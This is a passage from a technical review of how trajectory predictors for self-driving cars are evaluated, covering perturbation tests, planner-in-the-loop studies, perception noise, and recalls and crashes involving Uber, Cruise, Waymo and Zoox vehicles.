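The way researchers simulate missing data can distort the result. *Beyond Patterns* (2025) tests missing observations by replacing 20% or 40% of the frames with zeros. Unless the network also receives a label for the missing frames, it may process the zeros as real positions, so that the car appears to jump across the scene and back. A poor score would then reflect these false positions as much as the lost information.

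Deleting relevant agents also roughly tests how forecasts change when an agent is hidden. Suppose a van brakes for a child whom the self-driving car can't see. The van's recorded path is still the right answer, but the predictor has no data on the child who caused the braking. On this reading, the changes of 61.7% and 72.7% in Jost and colleagues' test suggest how much a forecast can depend on one or two agents being visible. A human driver might take the van's brake lights as a sign of something hidden, but the predictors described here receive positions and speeds, so they can respond only once the van has begun to slow.

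### Would real drivers have behaved this way?

The people in an edited scene were reacting to the original scene, so these tests depend on simulated behaviour, which Hagenus and colleagues consider a notable limitation. Navarro and colleagues warn that higher errors in scenes with simulated hostile drivers may come from implausible motion rather than a weakness in the predictor.

This objection applies to experiments that bend the road. A driver would normally slow down before a 31-degree bend, but the edited history can show a steady approach at the speed at which the tyres begin to slide. If a network has learned that drivers brake before bends, it is somewhat reasonable for it to forecast that this driver will go straight on. But the road does not continue straight, so a forecast that leaves it is wrong whatever the driver did earlier. The objection is weaker against a count of off-road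 forecasts than against a displacement error, because the count doesn't need a recorded future.

A subtler problem with deletions, raised in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023), is that the labellers judged agents one at a time, while the test removes them in groups. If two pedestrians block a car's path, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the car go. Roelofs and colleagues reduced this risk by telling labellers to mark an agent whenever they were unsure. But they also told them to mark only the nearest car in a queue. Deleting the cars ahead of it leaves that car stopped on an empty road for no visible reason, and it would be reasonable to forecast that it will soon drive off, followed by the recording car.

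Shortening a history avoids the objection altogether, because it changes what the predictor receives and leaves the traffic as it was.

Selecting scenes instead of editing them is another way to keep behaviour real. Navarro and colleagues also grouped Waymo scenes by road layout and held back the most distinct groups, mainly long, straight corridors with few crossings. On these scenes, minFDE₆ was 8% higher than on familiar layouts for MTR and Wayformer, 17% higher for Scene Transformer and 37% higher for AutoBot. It was 5% lower for the network without a map or neighbours, so the corridors were not inherently harder. The increases are much less severe than the failures on bent roads, but corridors are also a much gentler test, and their traffic probably differs in speed as well as layout.

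## Tests that connect the predictor to a driving system

A forecast affects safety only through how the car responds to it. A planner typically generates several candidate paths, uses the forecasts to score each one, and selects the path with the best score. The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) considers up to 40 paths that differ in acceleration and position in the lane. Its scoring formula gives a weight of 100 to collisions, 10 to passing too close to others, and 1 each to progress and comfort.

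### One forecast through a planner

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 25 metres from a crosswalk. Its planner charges 100 for a collision and 2 for braking. Two of the forecasts it receives are wrong:

- The forecast has the car behind 20 metres back, but it will be 15 metres back. There is room to brake in both cases, so carrying on costs 0, braking costs 2, and the error changes nothing.
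- The forecast has a pedestrian 1.8 metres from the centre of the car's path as the car passes, but she will be only 0.8 metres from it. The car is 2 metres wide, so it will hit her. With the right forecast, carrying on would have cost 100 and the planner would have braked.

Measured as a distance, the harmless error is five times as large as the dangerous one.

Wang measured how often changing the forecasts changes the planner's decision. A small predictor produced six joint futures for each scene, each pairing a path for the self-driving car with paths for all other agents. Wang then recombined the paths into new pairs and adjusted the probabilities so that each agent's individual forecast stayed the same. ADE and every other metric that scores agents separately therefore did not change.

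Across 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes, mixing the pairs changed the relative scores of the candidate paths in 87.9% of comparisons, their ranking in 26.5% and the chosen path in 8.1%. Most changes affected only paths that the planner would have rejected anyway. In one case where the choice changed, the planner accelerated at 2 m/s² with the original forecast and at 1 m/s² with the mixed one. The chosen path changed in only 3.0% of comparisons with a setting that made the planner less sensitive to the pairing. The experiment didn't establish which version led to better driving, partly because recorded traffic can't react to a different choice.

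Planning-aware metrics are meant to give more weight to forecast errors that matter for the self-driving car's planning. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) learns a cost function from recordings of human drivers, calculates how much the cost changes when an agent's forecast position moves slightly, and uses that sensitivity to weight the agent's error. When another car approaches head-on, a forecast that it will veer into the self-driving car's path gets a much higher weight than a forecast that it will steer away. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) applies the same idea to detection errors.

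However, if the weight depends only on the forecast position, a forecast that wrongly shows the oncoming car steering away gets a low weight, even though missing a collision is the worst mistake a predictor can make. The cost function comes from recorded driving, so its weights may also be wrong in scene types with few recordings.

### Forecast error and driving quality in 9,059 scenes

Da, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested whether lower forecast error goes with better driving. They trained MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer on Waymo and connected each to the same planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenes. The planner received six forecasts for each agent. They rated the driving by collisions, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and travel time, and correlated this rating with several measures of the forecasts. They reversed the sign of ADE, so a positive correlation would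 mean the car drove better where the error was lower.

| Measure of the forecasts | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| minFDE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Diversity of the forecasts | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Da and colleagues' combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

The car drove worse in scenes where the forecasts were more accurate, but the accuracy itself probably didn't cause this. Each correlation compares different scenes with the same predictor, and traffic moves faster in some scenes than in others. In a slow queue, errors in metres are small, but the car also makes little progress and has to stop and start. The separate results fit this explanation, since lower error went with slower and jerkier driving but had almost no relationship with collisions (correlations of 0.02 to 0.12). The study therefore shows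 that ADE is a poor guide to which scenes a car will handle well, but not that switching to a more accurate predictor should be expected to make driving worse.

Da and colleagues describe their tests as covering several planners, but their results table includes only one.

### A score that changes with the scene

Da and colleagues argue that what makes a good forecast depends on the scene. On a highway, most vehicles move steadily and the predictor only has to extrapolate accurately. At an intersection, the planner needs to know every plausible manoeuvre so that it can slow down early. Their score therefore combines accuracy and diversity:

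score = P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE

P is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. Diversity is the average of √(det Σ) over all time steps, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecasts at each step. If the forecasts at one step have a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it, √(det Σ) is 1 square metre.

The paper gives two examples of diversity, with values of about 0.35 and 0.06. Suppose the predictor with the more diverse forecasts has an ADE of 2 metres and the other has an ADE of 1.5 metres. In a scene with P = 0.9, the diverse predictor scores 0.1 and the more accurate one scores −0.1. In a scene with P = 0.1, they score −1.8 and −1.3. The diverse predictor scores higher when P is above 0.63, and the more accurate one scores higher when P is below it.

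In the example, the diverse predictor's score rises from −1.8 to 0.1 only because the scene is more critical. The table's correlations across scenes could therefore come largely from P, whatever the quality of the forecasts. Da and colleagues tested the score without the classifier, and without the classifier and one of the other two parts, but they did not test P alone. Even without this problem, correlations of 0.18 to 0.27 mean that the score accounts for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving quality.

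Diversity can also do harm, because the formula rewards spread even when the extra forecasts are implausible. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad point out in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* that an unlikely forecast of someone stepping off the pavement into the road can make the car brake unnecessarily. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places an agent could physically reach, but that would not rule out this forecast, since a pedestrian beside the road could step into it.

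The argument about scenes depends heavily on the classifier, because without it the combined score had a negative correlation with driving quality for two of the three predictors. Da and colleagues trained the classifier on scenes from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and report a precision of 89% on scenes they held back. Precision is the share of scenes labelled critical that are critical, so it doesn't count the critical scenes the classifier missed, which matter more for safety.

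The classifier is a network that could also fail in a new scene type. It covers only seven vehicles, including the self-driving car, and links two if they are less than 5 metres apart at the start of the observation. At a junction, two cars on a collision course may be much further apart than that. In the Taiwanese scooter traffic of HetroD, nearly everyone might be within 5 metres of someone else. The classifier could misclassify either scene and reward the wrong kind of forecast. Testing it separately on each scene type, with human labels, would show how serious the problem is.

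### When other drivers react

An earlier study identified one reason why scores on recorded traffic are a poor measure of driving performance. Suppose an automated car and a van are approaching a narrow gap. If the predictor forecasts that the van will wait, the planner keeps the car moving, and the van's driver has to brake. If it forecasts that the van will go first, the planner stops the car, and the van goes. Each forecast helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. In a recording, the van does the same thing whatever the predictor forecasts.

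Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this difference the dynamics gap. They trained predictors on traffic from the SUMMIT simulator, then used eight of them to drive a car through 50 scenes each in the same simulator, where other road users respond to the car. The car's planner was either RVO, which selects a velocity that avoids the forecast paths, or DESPOT, which searches many possible futures and allows for uncertainty. The driving score combined average speed, jerk and the share of time the car spent within 1 metre of another road user.

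ADE on recorded simulator traffic had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner, but ADE measured while the planner drove with the predictor's forecasts had a strong one. Tran and colleagues calculated that the dynamics gap accounted for 77% of the mismatch between ADE and driving with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. Counting only the agents that could affect the car's plan, the idea behind planning-aware metrics, accounted for 17% and 12%. These percentages are rough estimates because they overlap and each correlation rests on only eight predictors.

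Measuring ADE during driving is also of limited use for choosing a predictor, because a developer has to run the whole system to obtain it and can then measure driving performance directly.

Computing time also affected the driving scores. The table gives the scores with DESPOT, where higher is better. The simulation runs in real time in the first column of scores. It runs 10 and 30 times slower in the other two, which gives the planner more time to compute.

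| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

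In real time, the DESPOT planner drove best with the simple motion rules, because they let it examine more possible futures. The neural networks narrowed the gap as the planner got more time, but only the LSTM overtook constant velocity, and only slightly. HiVT and LaneGCN, which use maps and neighbours, stayed behind even at the slowest simulation speed, so computing time doesn't fully explain their weaker results in this test. A slow predictor would hinder a planner less if it needed only one forecast per decision, and newer hardware would shorten all the computing times.

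### Different planners, different results

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent predictors with two planners. One uses only the most likely forecast for each agent. The other, a contingency planner, prepares a separate plan for each of several possible futures. These plans all start with the same few steps, so the car can delay choosing one until it is clearer what the other agents will do.

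The predictors were trained on four datasets and tested in 50 scenes from a fifth, nuPlan. The scenes were chosen so that the car's path crossed another agent's and the two would reach the crossing point within 3 seconds of each other. The scenes include merges, lane changes, intersections and pedestrian crossings. "Mini" versions of the predictors have between 74% and 86% fewer parameters than the full versions. A driving score of 1 is perfect.

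| Predictor | minADE₆, nuPlan in general | minADE₆, the 50 scenes | Score, single forecast | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.57 m | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.57 m | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.64 m | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 0.69 m | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
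| Simple motion rules | 1.85–3.00 m | 1.52–2.93 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The learned predictors' errors were about 50% higher in the 50 interactive scenes, where accurate forecasts matter most, than in nuPlan generally. But small differences in error among them didn't determine how well the car drove. MTR-Mini had a slightly higher error than MTR but scored better with the contingency planner.

The choice of planner made a much larger difference. Every predictor scored better with the contingency planner, and only that planner clearly did better with learned forecasts than with simple motion rules. The single-forecast planner collided in 6 of 50 scenes (12%) even with perfect forecasts, so better prediction alone could not have prevented those collisions.

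AutoBot did worst with the single-forecast planner, probably because its forecasts changed most from one moment to the next. If the most likely forecast alternates between turning and going straight, a planner that follows only that forecast keeps changing its plan. But Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the consistency of forecasts over time and driving quality, so the importance of consistency probably depends on the planner.

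With the contingency planner, MTR's collision rate was 8% and MTR-Mini's was 2%. The test had 50 scenes, so these rates represent four collisions and one, too few to establish that the smaller network is safer. The other road users also followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did, so the test leaves out the reactions that Tran and colleagues found important.

### Ordinary and unusual scenes

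Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, measured how much planners gain from forecasts in two kinds of scene. The Val14 benchmark has 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes, many of which a car can handle by following its lane. InterPlan has 80 difficult scenes, in which the car must, for example, pass parked vehicles, respond to jaywalkers or change lanes in dense traffic. In both, simulated vehicles react to the car. The researchers scored each planner from 0 to 100 with its usual forecasts, with the agents' true future paths, and with no forecasts.

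| Planner | Val14: usual | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: usual | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68 | 64 | 55 | 37 | 25 | 22 |
| DIPP | 78 | 79 | 57 | 21 | 13 | 13 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 81 | 81 | 51 | 21 | 19 | 13 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | – | 40 | 42 | – | 31 |

Removing the forecasts made every planner worse, but making them perfect barely helped in ordinary scenes and lowered scores in unusual ones. In one example, DTPP hit a pedestrian at an intersection when given her true future path, but avoided her when it used its own inaccurate forecast. DTPP learned to score possible plans and to forecast at the same time, so accurate forecasts may be an unfamiliar input. Improving a predictor does not guarantee better driving, because the planner may not be able to use the improvement.

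PDM-Closed, the best planner in the table, forecasts that other agents will keep a constant velocity and follows its lane using hand-written rules. Its score fell by more than half in the unusual scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues raised it from 42 to 64 by letting the planner consider more paths, including ones in other lanes, without improving the forecasts. Much of the loss therefore came from the planner having too few paths to choose from. The drop is only approximate because InterPlan's score includes lane changes and Val14's does not.

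### Forecasts from real perception

Most of these tests give the predictor clean tracks. For example, the vehicle tracks in Waymo's dataset come from an offline perception system, chosen to keep the focus on agents' behavior rather than sensor noise (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). Software in a moving car has less time and can't use later observations to correct earlier ones.

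*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) replaced a dataset's tracks with the output of a real tracker, and forecasts got worse in crowded scenes where the tracker confused one agent with another. *EgoTraj-Bench* (2025) found that pedestrian predictors trained on clean overhead tracks did substantially worse when given noisy tracks from a first-person camera, though it recorded the people indoors.

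Such forecasts are also harder to score. Wang and colleagues explain that a researcher has to match every detected object to a real one before calculating an error. If the detector misses a pedestrian, she has no forecast and adds no displacement error, so a system could improve its ADE by ignoring everyone who is hard to detect. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (2022), Peri, Luiten and colleagues built simple baselines that exploited such weaknesses, and proposed metrics that score detection and forecasting together.

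Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) simulated imperfect perception for five predictors, including QCNet, in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*. Argoverse 2 contains objects up to 250 metres from the recording car, but the team assumed that the car's sensors could not detect objects more than 140 metres away or hidden behind another object. Other vehicles would have to report those objects by radio, and any error in the sender's estimate of its own position would carry over into the report.

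Ordinary sensor noise did little harm, but large errors in the radio reports increased forecast errors by up to six times. Smoothing the tracks with a Kalman filter still left errors up to four times as high. Retraining the predictors on noisy data limited the increase to 1.5 times, even with more noise than in training. The simulated sensor noise was Gaussian, without the persistent errors of a real tracker, so real sensor noise may do more harm than these tests found.

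Zabolotnii and colleagues tested predictors on real perception output. They replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of raw sensor data, recorded by a self-driving test car in Tartu, Estonia, through Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system. Autoware Mini detected and tracked pedestrians from laser readings and passed the tracks to one of four learned predictors or to a constant-velocity baseline. The predictor ran on a laptop and made new forecasts every 0.4 seconds, each covering the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

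| Predictor | One forecast | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | Too slow |

When each network was limited to one forecast, none beat constant velocity. PECNet and SGNet don't assign probabilities to their forecasts, so Zabolotnii and colleagues picked one at random, which puts these two at a disadvantage. GATraj and MUSE-VAE do assign probabilities, but even their most likely forecasts were less accurate than constant velocity. MUSE-VAE, the only predictor that used a map, was the least accurate. It had done better than SGNet and GATraj on nuScenes, which suggests that what it had learned about maps did not transfer to Tartu.

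Poor generalisation by the networks can't explain all of the higher errors, because the constant-velocity model, which involves no learning, had about three times the error that Zabolotnii and colleagues list for it on ETH/UCY (1.61 metres against 0.52). Noisy tracks probably explain part of this, especially since the "true" paths in Tartu came from the same tracker as the inputs. Many people in the recordings were standing still, which favours constant velocity.

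The system often detected pedestrians only when they were close to the car, too late to collect the full 3.2 seconds of history. When Zabolotnii and colleagues cut the history from eight positions to two, the error for the best of five forecasts rose by 13% for GATraj, 25% for PECNet and 58% for SGNet. A predictor's accuracy with a full history is therefore not a reliable measure of its accuracy for someone who has just come into view.

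The study used networks that hadn't been retrained on tracks from Autoware Mini, and Salehi and colleagues' results suggest that retraining might have helped considerably. The pedestrians were recordings, so they couldn't react to the car. The study measures how forecasts deteriorate inside a real driving system, but not whether they would have led to collisions.

### Driving models with no separate forecast

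End-to-end driving models use a single network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Some also forecast the motion of other agents, but others don't output positions that researchers could compare with the agents' actual positions. A world model, for instance, may predict the next camera images instead. Researchers therefore score the planned path on whether it leads to a collision, leaves too little time to avoid one, goes off the road or makes too little progress.

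Researchers have to calculate these scores separately for each type of scene to find where a system is weak. SparseDrive, for example, had a higher collision rate in Singapore than in Boston. Distelzweig and colleagues made a similar comparison for learned planners that receive tracked objects rather than camera images. DiffusionPlanner, a network that imitates human drivers, scored 91 in the ordinary Val14 scenes and 26 in the unusual interPlan ones, even with a hand-written rule to choose the best of its 15 proposed paths.

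When an end-to-end model scores poorly in one type of scene, such as roundabouts, the score doesn't show whether the model failed to detect a car, misjudged where it would go or planned a poor path around it. With a separate predictor, a researcher can replace the forecasts with the true paths and see whether the driving improves, but an end-to-end model may have no place to insert those paths.

Another option is to train a model with and without a forecasting task. *From Forecasting to Planning* (2025) did this with a model that predicts future camera images. On the NAVSIM benchmark, learning to predict images led to fewer collisions, larger safety margins and fewer departures from the road, but also to less progress. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile probably depends on the scene. Extra caution at a crosswalk delays the car by a few seconds, but hesitating while joining a motorway can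 put it in danger.

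## Crashes, recalls and road restrictions in deployed vehicles

According to official documents, a wrong forecast contributed to a handful of collisions involving self-driving cars. In the United States, these documents come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates selected accidents and publishes its findings, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls. For each recall, the manufacturer has to file a report describing the defect, the number of vehicles affected and the remedy. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

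Companies write the recall reports themselves and include little technical detail. None of the reports discussed below gives a forecast error in metres or identifies the type of predictor, so some of the faulty forecasts may have come from hand-written rules instead of a neural network.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s), with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

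Uber's software assigned each detected object to a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, then generated possible paths from the object's earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. If the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. It treated an object of class "other" as stationary. It assigned no set goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their speed to predict a crossing as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. In this case, the software never classified the person as a pedestrian.

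| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
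| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The Uber car's software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. The software then held off braking for 1 second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

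Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at its speed before braking. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before the impact would therefore have left just enough room to stop. If the system had tracked the pedestrian without interruption, even a simple constant-velocity forecast would probably have shown her crossing into the car's lane.

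The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. It mentions path prediction only in its findings, where it criticises Uber for not managing the risk from its software's known limitations. The rest of Uber's Volvo XC90 test fleet had been running the same system. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision.

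The crash clearly shows that a wrong forecast can contribute to a death, but it is weaker evidence about current learned predictors because the error came from how Uber's software linked classes, goals and tracks. The benchmarks described earlier would not have exposed that error, since they supply each agent's class and an unbroken history.

### Recalls that name a wrong forecast

In June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors's robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in the junction to avoid a frontal collision, but the other car went straight and hit it on the rear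 right side.

Most drivers in a right-turn lane do turn right, so the forecast had some basis, but the oncoming car's speed made a turn less likely. Under the friction limit that Bahari and colleagues used for their bent roads, a car at 40 mph can't take a bend with a radius of less than about 47 metres, and most city corners are much tighter than that. The driver would have had to brake sharply to make the turn.

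Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind, and the police considered the other driver most at fault. With only one event, the true rate is very uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval extends up to about one in 22,000. The count leaves out turns in which the forecast was wrong but nobody crashed.

Nine months later, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car at first detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The bus was slowing down, but the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late.

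In this case, the software gave an assumption about the hidden front section priority over the visible motion of the rear section. A constant-velocity forecast based on the rear section alone would soon have shown the gap closing. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks before the crash.

In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. Both happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

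Waymo calls the arrangement exceptionally rare, which is plausible. If a hundred human drivers had passed the pickup, one might have misjudged it. Cars that share a predictor, however, are likely to make the same mistake in the same scene, so one unusual vehicle can cause several collisions before the company reacts.

In April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, and plan its own path on that basis.

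As with the invented pedestrian at the kerb, minFDE would not reflect this error if any of the predicted modes had the car stopping. Zoox found in simulations that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Stopping distance is a likely reason. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph but 9 metres from 25 mph, so at low speed it can wait until the other driver's intention is clear before braking.

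Incorrectly forecasting a collision can also cause a crash. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars that had braked too hard. In one case, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly from behind, and the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision", according to Zoox's chronology for its March 2025 recall. In the other, the car braked for a cyclist alongside it, but Zoox doesn't specify whether a forecast was the cause. The recall covered 258 vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Zoox didn't consider either issue a defect, but filed the recall in light of NHTSA's position.

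NHTSA was already investigating Cruise over three similar rear-end collisions. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible reasons the vehicles braked: a wrong forecast for the road user close behind, sensors that became less precise at short range, and an unnecessary response to something ahead. Cruise doesn't break the incidents down by cause, so the recall is only partial evidence of a forecasting problem.

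| Recall | Vehicles | Wrong forecast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2022 | 80 | Oncoming car would turn right | Left turns across traffic suspended, smaller service area, then new software |
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | Articulated bus would keep moving | New software two days after the crash |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Motion of a towed pickup | New software from December 2023 |
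| Cruise, August 2024 | 1,194 | Paths of road users close behind (one of three possible reasons) | Several software updates |
| Zoox, March 2025 | 258 | A collision that was not going to happen | New software in July and November 2024 |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | Car in a driveway would pull out | Service limited to slower roads, then new software |

The vehicle counts include every car running the software, though in most of these cases only one or two made the mistake.

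All six recalls concern city driving, but these fleets did most of their driving in cities, so the recalls aren't evidence that forecasts are less reliable there than on highways. Half of the recalls involved an unusual vehicle or a driver who broke a lane rule. Such cases are so rare in the benchmarks that they hardly affect the average error.

### Failures to read the scene

Other recalls concern mistakes in a car's own path, or things it failed to detect or understand. A predictor can't forecast the path of someone who is missing from its input. For example, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco in May 2025 and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, explains that the software could lose track of a person lying right next to the car.

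Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis because they failed to detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). An earlier Zoox recall covered robotaxis that tended to cross lane lines near intersections (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, 2025). Waymo recalled cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The problem seems to have persisted after the update meant to fix it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars, and most of the violations had happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

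Waymo's most serious problems in 2026 were on freeways. In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

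The update did not solve the problem. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break. In this manoeuvre, a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to slow traffic and stop anyone overtaking (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

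California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the issues, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its other markets, which Potter counts as the company's second such halt in California this year (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

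Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes and still has no permanent remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents. The second concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this problem on 6 November.

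These events happened on a type of road where Westny and colleagues found forecasting comparatively easy. But cones and patrol cars change which lanes are open, and a test on recorded traffic doesn't measure whether a car can identify the open lanes. A ranking of road types by forecast error can therefore differ a lot from a ranking by how well the whole car drives.

Forecasts may have played some part. A predictor whose input includes the permanent lanes but not the cones might predict that traffic will continue in a closed lane, and one that classifies a zigzagging patrol car as an ordinary vehicle might predict a gap beside it. Forecasting errors do not appear in any of the official explanations, so the freeway ban is not evidence that Waymo's forecasts of other road users failed.

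In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating. The cause is not yet known. The car may have predicted the child's path wrongly, detected the child late or had too little time to stop in any case.

No company cited a wrong forecast in the 2026 recalls described here. Predictors may have improved, companies may now describe faults in more general terms, or more of the newer systems may be end-to-end models, whose faults are hard to attribute to forecasting.

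### Crash rates and unpublished errors

The best public evidence of how often failures happen is a fleet's crash rate. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. A peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Over those miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

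Intersections and pedestrians are among the harder things to predict, so these results are good evidence that forecast errors seldom lead to injuries in the complete system. The planner can leave a safety margin and gets new forecasts several times a second, so there is time to correct most errors. The results are much weaker evidence about the predictor alone, because they also depend on sensors, planning and cautious speeds.

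The comparison also covers only surface streets, in cities that Waymo had mapped and chosen to serve. It can't be used to judge the same cars on freeways, another company's cars, or driving in traffic like Taiwan's. Splitting crashes by type is useful, but splitting them by road layout would require far more miles of driving. A fleet might cover only a few hundred thousand miles on roundabouts, with too few crashes to distinguish a good predictor from a poor one.

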